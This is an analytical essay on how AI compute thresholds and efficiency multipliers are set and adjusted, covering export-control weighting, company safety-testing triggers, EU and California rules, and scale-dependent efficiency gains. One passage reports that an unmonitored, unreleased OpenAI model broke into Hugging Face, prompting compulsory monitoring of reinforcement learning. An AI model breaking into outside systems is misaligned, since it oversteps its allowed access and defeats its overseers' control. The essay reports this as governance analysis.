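No AI law in force multiplies a developer's FLOP by a measured efficiency factor. Lawmakers have mostly adjusted the threshold, or what counts towards it, instead. The nearest precedent is in US export controls, which have used a weighted measure of computing power since 2006. The closest AI companies have come was in 2023 and 2024, when three of them promised to run new safety tests whenever effective compute had grown by a set multiple.

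### Adjusted Peak Performance

In April 2006 the US Department of Commerce began rating computers for export by their Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). It measures speed, not a total count of operations. The formula is a weighted sum over all the processors in a computer:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak rate of additions and multiplications on 64-bit numbers, in trillions per second. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is measured in weighted teraflops (WT).

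A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, which suits scientific simulations. To qualify for the higher weight, it needs at least two vector units and at least eight vector registers (small stores inside the processor) that each hold 64 numbers or more. The multimedia features of ordinary chips work similarly on a smaller scale, but they did not meet this definition in 2006.

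Two worked examples in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) show that the weights can reverse the ranking of two computers. A Cray XT3 with 4,096 ordinary AMD processors had a peak speed of about 21.3 trillion operations per second, compared with about 18.5 trillion for a Cray X1E with 1,024 vector processors. After weighting, the X1E rates 16.6 WT, 2.6 times the XT3's 6.4 WT.

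The change was meant to produce this reversal, because the older formula, in use since 1991, had come to overrate computers built from ordinary processors. It was also hard to apply, because exporters sometimes needed a manufacturer's confidential design details, and experts disagreed about the result even with those details. The United States and Japan proposed APP in 2005, and the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, accepted it unanimously.

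The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted a single numerical rating for each computer that was easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit. A rating based on two fixed weights meets these conditions, and an exporter can usually calculate it from sales literature. A compute multiplier for an AI model is also a single number, but measuring it requires experiments, it depends heavily on software, and an auditor would need access to the developer's methods.

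APP is simple because it leaves out some large sources of computing power. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has a rating of zero. A cluster connected by a standard network such as Ethernet or InfiniBand has the same rating as its fastest single machine, however many machines it contains. The formula would be useless for measuring AI training, which mostly uses numbers shorter than 64 bits and spreads the work over thousands of networked machines.

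Since October 2023, US export rules for AI chips have used a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip that performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. The FLOP counts in AI laws are not weighted by bit length.

### When companies promised to test again

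Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks in which they promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and add protections if they find any. Thorough tests take weeks of specialists' time, so a company needs a rule for when a model has changed enough to test again. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all based that rule on effective compute, with thresholds of a twofold, fourfold and sixfold increase respectively.

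OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set the strictest numerical threshold for testing. OpenAI promised to test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including whenever there was "a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". The company's announcement of the framework, quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, also applied the rule during training runs, so a single large run could require several rounds of tests.

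OpenAI did not define effective compute. If the term includes algorithmic gains, as it usually does, any breakthrough that more than doubled effective compute would already have required new tests. But OpenAI listed breakthroughs separately, so it may have meant something closer to raw compute, or it may only have wanted to cover gains that its measure would miss.

The same framework also used a compute multiplier to describe a dangerous ability. OpenAI would rate a model "critical", its highest risk level, if the model could carry out AI research entirely on its own, for example by finding and validating a twofold improvement in compute efficiency.

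In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also committed to testing them every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The policy defined "scaling" as making AI systems more capable, whether by using more training compute or by improving the algorithms.

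The second version is the most detailed of the three companies' texts. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a quick preliminary assessment decides whether a model needs comprehensive testing. It does if it is "notably more capable" than the last model that went through such testing, which means that at least one of two conditions holds:

- The model does notably better on automated tests in risky fields, by an amount equivalent to at least four times the effective compute.
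- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities have accumulated.

Anthropic defined effective compute as a measure based on scaling trends that accounts for both FLOP and algorithmic improvements. Effective compute rises by a factor of K when a pretrained model's performance on the relevant tasks improves as much as it would with K times the initial training compute. Anthropic planned to track it on a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science during pretraining, but called the choice of method an open research question. This is the scaling-curve calculation described earlier, with data chosen for their relevance to danger.

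The second condition used a fixed time interval because Anthropic had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning, better prompts or software that lets a model act as an agent. The fourfold trigger therefore covered only pretraining. If a model met neither condition, the policy required no further testing, although the executive in charge of the policy could still order it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, allowed the largest increase in effective compute between evaluations. The company aimed to evaluate its models "every 6x in effective compute and for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress", but did not define effective compute. It planned to design warning tests that a model would trigger well before it became dangerous, so that a model that had not triggered them could not become dangerous before the next round of testing.

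How often such rules require tests depends on how fast effective compute grows. The effective compute of the best models has grown about 33-fold a year since late 2024, according to a rough estimate based on Epoch AI's index. At that rate, models would reach a twofold trigger every two and a half months, a fourfold one about every five months and a sixfold one every six months. If raw compute stayed constant and efficiency grew threefold a year, reaching the fourfold trigger would take 15 months, so Anthropic's six-month limit would require a test first.

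A buffer has to be larger than the step between tests. Anthropic's first policy paired a fourfold step with a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model that had just passed its tests should still be below the danger level with six times the effective compute. This left a factor of 1.5 for measurement error. In a review of the policy's first year, available on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it had not designed the tests in one field to establish this buffer. It could not confidently predict such a margin with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic judged the risk minimal at the time, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

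The problem is more serious for the buffer than for the step. A company can compare two of its pretrained models on the same data, and the likely error is acceptable for a fourfold rule. It is much harder to predict how much more compute a model would need before it could help someone build a weapon, because that requires a scaling curve for the dangerous ability itself.

Anthropic also used effective compute to define one of its danger levels. Its 2024 policy required stronger protections for a model that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". In an appendix, Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the best model had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, and it defined dramatic acceleration as two years of such growth in a single year, or roughly 1,000-fold (35²).

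### What became of the triggers

Google DeepMind dropped both of its intervals in the second version of its framework, in February 2025. It promised regular evaluations instead, and said it might test more often if the pace of progress made its safety buffer inadequate.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards do not address. It has no compute trigger. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially extend what AI can do (even if only staff use them), and small models that turn out unexpectedly capable. If forecasts suggest that a model still in training could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI picks a checkpoint to test.

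The change log lists twelve changes but does not mention the removal of the twofold trigger. OpenAI explained its changes to testing in general by saying that advances in reasoning could "unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm", so it was releasing better models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. This is also a plausible reason to drop a compute trigger, though OpenAI did not present it as one. The new version also removes the twofold efficiency improvement from the description of critical risk and refers instead to the time a model needs to produce a new generation of models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3.

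Anthropic kept its trigger for longer. It had already extended the calendar interval from three months to six in October 2024, after finishing one round of tests three days late, because it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticised the looser wording. Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether the four-times or six-month mark had passed, and the post called for a firm commitment to full tests at least every six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy disputed the criticism in the comments.

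Two revisions in 2025 dealt with other matters. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0, which centers on regular Risk Reports covering all its deployed models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now also aims for independent outside review of these reports. According to an online summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, if a model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how the risks have changed. The older phrase, "notably more capable", was tied to a number that outsiders could at least ask about.

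Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research in a similar way. The company now asks whether AI could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. In April 2026, it clarified that the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve would have to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough.

By 2025, capability thresholds were already the most common type in company safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, through which the large developers coordinate on safety, treats them as a compromise because they are closer to actual harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk itself. Its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes compute thresholds as "at best" a first filter, since they can miss small models with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large harmless ones.

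OpenAI now uses compute thresholds for legal compliance but relies on capability in its own Preparedness Framework. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the California and EU laws, covers the models that those laws define by their FLOP. The Preparedness Framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds", and OpenAI (2026) described it as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026.

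Capability-based rules have a weakness too, because someone has to know or guess how capable the model is. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to Constantin's summary of chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account, nobody was monitoring the model because the company "underestimated what it could do" (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its model Sol. This monitoring takes about 20% extra compute.

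That new duty still starts at a capability level, so it could fail if a developer underestimates a model again. A compute trigger would not depend on the developer's opinion of the model, but it could also have missed this one, for instance if most of the new ability came from a modest amount of reinforcement learning. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a simpler rule that would require a developer to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The rule sets no multiple, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to put it into practice.

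### A lower line for biological models

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, contained the clearest risk weight any government has adopted. It set the compute threshold for reporting 1,000 times lower for models trained using "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA and protein sequences.

The order's threshold of 10²³ FLOP covered fairly small models. For example, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion units of DNA sequence takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a hundredth of the European threshold. A single threshold for all types of model, if set low enough to cover this one, would also cover many ordinary chatbots.

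The order did not define "primarily". If it means more than half, as it usually does, the weight falls from 1,000 to 1 once biological data make up half or less of the total. A developer could then get the higher threshold by adding enough ordinary text to a biological dataset, without removing any of the biological data. A weight that rose with the amount of biological data would prevent this, but regulators would have to inspect the dataset to apply it.

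Both thresholds were provisional, since the order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*), which also ended the biological threshold. California's SB 53 has a single threshold for all fields, and a genome model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP falls well below it.

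### Updating the European threshold

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act directs the European Commission to amend the Act's compute threshold when necessary, in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The threshold is still the original 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a type of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

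Negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. If efficiency has since grown between 3× and 10× a year, a result that took 10²⁵ FLOP then would now take between 10²² and 4 × 10²³. At those rates, a threshold meant to track a fixed level of ability should have fallen by a factor of at least 27.

However, the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as newer models surpass those that were advanced in 2023. The compute used to train the leading models may well have grown too, so the Commission could use this definition to justify raising the threshold, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The Act lists algorithmic improvement as a ground for amending the threshold but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it.

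The Commission can also deal with models one at a time. It may designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the model is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy use
- the types of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
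- results on benchmarks, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high from 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The European Commission's power to designate models as posing systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, is the closest current law comes to a model-by-model adjustment. An efficient model with excellent test scores and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could face the same duties as one with five times the compute. The annex doesn't give weights or a formula for combining the criteria, so a developer cannot calculate in advance whether its model will be designated. The Commission can consider efficiency, capability and domain together without counting one improvement twice, but it has to justify each decision.

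Pistillo and colleagues similarly recommend using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, together with a mechanism for updating the threshold.

### Counting modifications

Another kind of adjustment determines whose FLOP are counted, and for what purpose. Many companies take a finished model and train it further. If each of them became responsible for the whole model, a small firm that fine-tuned a frontier model for customer service would take on a frontier developer's duties.

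Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP.

Developers often keep their training compute secret, so under the guidelines a company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify the model in the example is therefore above the line only if it does not know the original figure. The guidelines are not binding law, but they set out how the Commission interprets the Act.

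California had considered a similar rule in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered fine-tuned versions of the largest models if the developer used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning, as Pistillo and colleagues describe. That compute threshold was three tenths of the bill's main threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which is close to the European fraction. But it was fixed, while the European threshold rises with the original model's training compute.

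SB 53, which became law a year later, has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A laboratory that uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, though neither stage would exceed the threshold alone. The law does not cover the small firm from the earlier example, because it applies only to developers who have themselves used, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on the model.

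This rule gives every operation a weight of 1, whatever the stage of training. It is easy to apply, but it assumes that a FLOP of reinforcement learning adds as much danger as a FLOP of pretraining. The European one-third rule makes the same assumption, so a modification that uses 5% of the original compute does not make the modifier a provider, even if it greatly improves the model's hacking skills.

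SB 53 directs the Department of Technology, in its yearly reviews of the law's definitions, to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. The Commerce Department wanted much the same qualities from APP. Raw compute meets these criteria better than a measured multiplier does. The lower threshold that McCandlish proposed would also fit these criteria, because developers would have nothing new to measure.

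### Where the numbers came from

The documents that set these numbers mostly explain why some adjustment is useful. They give much less support for the particular value.

| Adjustment | Published basis for the number | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APP weights of 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.9 reflects the share of peak speed observed in real applications | In use for computers; AI chips have a different measure |
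| OpenAI's 2× trigger | None | Dropped in April 2025 |
| Anthropic's 4× trigger | None in the 2024 text; the 2023 policy paired it with a 6× buffer | Policy rewritten in February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind's 6× trigger | A general aim of leaving a safety buffer | Dropped in February 2025 |
| 10²³ line for biological models | None in the order | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU one-third rule | A modification of this size is presumed to change the model significantly | In the Commission's guidelines |

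Only the vector weight is based on measurements, which the Bureau of Industry and Security did not include in its guide. Anyone with access to a vector supercomputer could still check the weight by running the applications and seeing whether they reached about 90% of peak speed.

The companies' multiples are harder to check because none of the three published the evidence needed to do so. To choose between 2× and 6×, a developer would need to know how quickly a dangerous ability can appear as effective compute grows, and how inaccurate its tests can be. If an ability goes from absent to serious within a threefold increase, a sixfold interval is too long and a twofold one may be adequate. Anthropic admitted that it could not predict its buffer with confidence, which suggests that nobody had this information in 2024.

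The biological weight of 1,000 has the largest effect of all these numbers and the least explanation. A weight of 100 would have put the biological threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a weight of 10,000 would have put it at 10²². The order gives no reason for choosing 1,000 over either. A legislator who wanted to revive the threshold would have to find evidence for it elsewhere.

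## Is a multiplier the same at every scale and for every architecture?

An efficiency multiplier can be a fixed number only if the new recipe saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Many improvements to language models come close to this. A few of the most valuable ones save a far larger share at large scale, and some tricks that help small models may do nothing for large ones.

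### Parallel and crossing curves

On a graph with logarithmic axes, a recipe's reducible loss falls in a nearly straight line as training compute grows. The multiplier is the horizontal distance between the reference recipe's line and the new recipe's line, and if the lines are parallel, that distance is constant. In the shortcut formula r^(−1/γ), parallel lines mean that both recipes share the exponent γ and that r, the ratio of their reducible losses at equal compute, is the same at every scale. The multiplier then stays constant even as the difference between the two losses shrinks towards zero. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) uses this condition to derive a single multiplier for a new architecture, but treats the shared exponent as a hypothesis because its proof covers only models of a fixed size.

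Lines with different slopes cross somewhere. Suppose reducible loss falls as C^−0.05 for the reference recipe and as C^−0.06 for the new method, and the two are equal at 10²⁰ FLOP. To find the effective compute of a new model trained with C FLOP, set the losses equal:

(C_eff/10²⁰)^−0.05 = (C/10²⁰)^−0.06

C_eff/10²⁰ = (C/10²⁰)^1.2

multiplier = C_eff/C = (C/10²⁰)^0.2

| Compute of the new model (FLOP) | Multiplier | Effective compute (FLOP) |
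| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.4 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10²⁰ | 1 | 10²⁰ |
| 10²² | 2.5 | 2.5 × 10²² |
| 10²⁵ | 10 | 10²⁶ |
| 10²⁶ | 16 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |

A developer who tried the method at 10¹⁸ FLOP would probably abandon it. A regulator who measured the multiplier at 10²² FLOP and applied it to a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would calculate an effective compute of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the true figure. Something similar has happened with real architectures. Ho and colleagues note that some older designs can be more efficient than the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, when both are small.

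Small errors in the exponent change the multiplier a great deal over such distances. The multiplier at 10²⁵ FLOP would be 3.2 if the new method's exponent were 0.055, and 32 if it were 0.065. Published exponents differ by nearly that much between studies. A survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) includes values of 0.048 and 0.052. An evaluator therefore has to fit both recipes on the same data rather than take each exponent from a different paper.

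When the lines are not parallel, even "the multiplier at 10²⁵ FLOP" is ambiguous, because either the new model or the reference model could be the one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. A model trained with the new method using 10²⁵ FLOP has a multiplier of 10. But the new method needs 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match a reference model trained with 10²⁵, which is a multiplier of 6.8. Research papers often report the second figure. A regulator needs the first, because it starts from the compute the developer used.

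### Which improvements depended on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, tested real improvements to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated. The team started with a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

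| Change | Gain |
| --- | --- |
| Rescaling signals before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent as the optimizer | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |

The gains did not multiply. Reverting four components together reduced efficiency by 1.33×, but multiplying the losses from reverting each one separately gives 3.55×. An old component may work badly in a new model because the other components don't suit it, so reverting it alone can exaggerate the value of the newer version. An evaluator who multiplied the published gains of every technique in a recipe would likewise overstate their combined gain.

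Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains changed with scale. They compared transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory. The scaling exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. A transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, and the team treated its scaling curve as parallel to the modern transformer's.

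The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers divide compute between parameters and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing parameters much faster than training text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Kaplan's rule works well near the scales it was based on but gets worse beyond them, so the correction helps more in larger runs.

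At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute level the paper uses for 2023, the extrapolated gains are 352× for moving from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7× for the correction, and 2.6× for everything else tested or taken from the literature, for a total of about 3,360×. Because the gains multiply, the paper uses their logarithms to calculate each one's share of the total, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88%. An earlier version, summarised in MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put their share at 91% for a budget of 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

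The share of the gain that comes from the two scale-dependent changes is more reliable than the total. The largest transformer took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation to 2023 covers a factor of more than 60,000. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% gives a total between 485× and 35,860×, even with the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where the team had measurements. The two changes still account for most of the gain throughout that range. The LSTM's exponent could also improve with better tuning, since researchers have spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than on scaling transformers.

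The choice of reference recipe can determine whether there seems to be any algorithmic progress at all. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who keeps the same modern architecture and increases its training compute every year. The multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2× against an ordinary transformer because the architecture has not changed. Both results are correct, but a regulator who used the LSTM would record rapid algorithmic progress even though the developer had only increased its compute.

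Scale-dependent gains also favour developers with large budgets. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the MIT team's earlier figures to compare a gain of 21,400× when budgets grow as they did historically with a gain of 155× at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought concludes that a hard limit on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than a steady threefold yearly fall in required compute suggests, because the limit would prevent part of that fall. The argument is plausible for pretraining, but it assumes that the next important discoveries will also need large runs.

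### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, provides evidence at small scale. Participants compete to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as possible, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The main track allows about 124 million active parameters, as in the smallest version of GPT-2, and holds the data constant. Each record comes with its architecture, training curves and time.

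The contest measures time, but the estimated FLOP of the winning runs fell almost as fast as their time. Gains that save time without saving operations, such as keeping the chips busier, contributed only about 1.1× over the whole contest. Measured from GPT-2's release in 2019, the total saving is about 30×, or 1.6× a year. That annual rate is close to the one the MIT experiments imply at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and well below the usual estimate of 3× a year for models of all sizes.

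The agreement is partly a coincidence. The MIT figure covers 2012 to 2023, and much of it comes from the switch to transformers, which GPT-2 already used. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the experiments imply a gain of 2.9× and the speedrun's average rate implies 6.8×. Some of the difference may come from tricks that work only at the contest's scale. Keller Jordan, the contest's founder, has said that some of the innovations are unlikely to work in larger models, and the gains do look slightly bigger in small ones.

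### Scale or poor tuning?

Poor settings can also make a multiplier appear to change with scale. Researchers have run into this problem with optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters after each batch of text. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten newer optimizers with AdamW, the usual choice. The best ones reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 at 1.2 billion. If that trend continued, they would save no compute in a frontier model.

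A few months later, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a steady gain of about 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues adjusted two settings, the learning rate and weight decay, by specific rules as the models grew. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly disappeared. Wen and colleagues had tuned their smaller models thoroughly but extrapolated the settings for the largest, where they found the smallest gain. Qiu and colleagues' result is therefore the better guide to what the optimizers can do, at least up to 1.4 billion parameters.

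Tuning matters most in small models, which are the ones evaluators can afford to train. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not fit a reliable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. The share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. An evaluator who tunes the small reference models too little will measure losses that are too high, fit a reference curve that is too steep, and underestimate a large model's multiplier.

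Some changes do seem to alter the slope even after careful tuning. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate settings for each architecture. Its best design starts training with a shallow network and adds layers partway through. This design needed 1.55 times less compute than a standard transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 times less at 1.2 × 10²¹, and the paper projects 2.7 times less at 10²⁵. The multiplier grows by about 12% with each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 58% in the crossing-curves example.

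### Models that use only some of their parameters

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It can therefore store much more than a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, with the same number of FLOP. Its FLOP count includes only the active parameters, so it is a poor guide to how much the model can learn.

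In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group to measure the difference. One of them, Ling-mini-beta, has 17.5 billion parameters and uses 0.85 billion of them for each token. Trained on a trillion tokens, it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text. By the 6ND formula, training Ling-mini-beta took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP and training the dense model took about 3.7 × 10²², so Ling-mini-beta's multiplier is about 7. A regulator who mistakenly used its total parameters would get about 10²³ FLOP, almost three times the dense model's figure.

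The formula fitted by Tian and colleagues implies that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows by about a quarter for every tenfold increase in compute, so a multiplier of 7 at 10²² FLOP would become about 14 at 10²⁵. Researchers don't agree on the size or the trend. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2×, while Forethought cites another paper's estimate of 20× at just 10²⁰ FLOP. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly shifts the scaling curve without changing its slope.

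| Change | Growth of the multiplier per tenfold increase in compute | Largest run compared (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer instead of LSTM | about 1.9× | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Mixture of experts instead of dense model | about 1.3× | 4 × 10²² |
| Adding layers during training | about 1.1× | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Newer optimizer instead of AdamW | none, or a decline | about 10²¹ |

The European threshold is more than 200 times the compute used in the largest of these runs. Leading developers may have better evidence from their own models, but public multipliers for frontier models are extrapolations.

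The amount of text a model handles at once also affects its multiplier. Attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones, takes more operations as the text gets longer, and the 6ND formula doesn't count those operations. The new architecture in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* needs fewer of them than an ordinary mixture-of-experts transformer, so its multiplier grows with the length of the text.

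### Numerical precision and other kinds of data

Training with numbers that have fewer bits makes chips faster but each operation less exact. Suppose a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, and the chips perform twice as many operations per second, each 5% less useful. The multiplier falls to 0.95, but raw compute doubles over the same training time, so effective compute rises by a factor of 1.9. The adjustment works if the evaluator measures the multiplier at the precision the developer used. If a law weighted each operation by its length in bits, as US chip export rules do, the raw figure would stay the same and the multiplier would have to be 1.9.

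Many runs mix precisions, which makes a weighted count harder to produce. For example, Wen and colleagues stored parameters as 32-bit numbers and intermediate results as 16-bit numbers.

Models of images or proteins pose a more basic problem, because they share no test with language models. Even when neither model has learned anything, a language model that guesses at random among 50,257 tokens has a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.8, while a protein model that guesses at random among 20 amino acids has a loss of ln 20, or 3.0.

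An evaluator can still compare a protein model with an older protein recipe, but a multiplier of 4 on that scale measures something different from a multiplier of 4 for a chatbot, even though both are calculated the same way. Ho and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halved about every nine months, close to their own figure for language. Similar rates of progress do not provide a way to convert between the two fields' multipliers, so a rule that covers both still needs separate thresholds or a risk weight.

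### Better data

Training on a trillion tokens of careful explanations takes as many FLOP as training on a trillion tokens of spam, so better data can improve a model without changing its training compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of data and model recipes. They combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, and trained each combination with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They couldn't compare the models by loss because the datasets differed, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, the newest data gave a multiplier of 12 and the newest model recipe gave 3.7.

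Multiplying these figures gives 44×, but the measured joint gain of 1.57× a year comes to only about 15× over the six years. As in the MIT experiments, the separate gains overstate what the changes achieve together.

A dataset's multiplier depends strongly on the benchmarks used to measure it. The Pile, a large collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because their tests are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Such a result could mislead a regulator worried about biology or hacking, since scientific papers and code might be the most relevant data.

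Developers can also make a model weaker in one subject on purpose. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), filtering a subject out of the training data lowered the scaling exponent for that subject. The filtered model therefore falls further behind an unfiltered one as compute grows. A general multiplier would overstate such a model's ability in that subject, and the error would increase with scale.

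Whether filtering training data helps can depend on the amount of compute. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, with five filtered versions. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results at low compute but the best at high compute, because large models trained for many passes could learn from pages that the filters had removed. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training would take at least 10³⁰ FLOP for this reversal to happen with a full collection of 240 trillion tokens, so good filters should remain useful at the compute budgets of 2026.

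### Is a rough multiplier better than none?

A rule based on raw compute implicitly gives every model a multiplier of 1, which is a poor estimate for many models. Even at the small scale of Patel and Han's experiments, a 2025 recipe with 2025 data was about 15 times as efficient as its 2019 counterpart.

If errors are measured as ratios, an estimated multiplier is better than no adjustment whenever it lies between 1 and the square of the true multiplier. For a true multiplier of 10, any estimate between 1 and 100 is an improvement. In the crossing-curves example, the outdated estimate of 2.5 is wrong by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP, while raw compute is wrong by a factor of 10. But for a true multiplier of 1.3, any estimate above 1.7 is worse than no adjustment. So is any estimate below 1, such as one from a test at a scale below the crossing point.

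A rough multiplier is less useful for distinguishing developers with similar multipliers. Suppose two recipes have true multipliers of 4 and 6, and an evaluator can measure each to within a factor of 2. The first could be measured as 8 and the second as 3, so a threshold might catch the less efficient developer and miss the more efficient one. Lowering the raw threshold would avoid that mistake and require no measurement. But a multiplier of about 7 for a model like Ling-mini-beta is large enough to be worth using even if the true value is 4 or 12.

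## How should reinforcement learning, distillation and reasoning at inference be counted?

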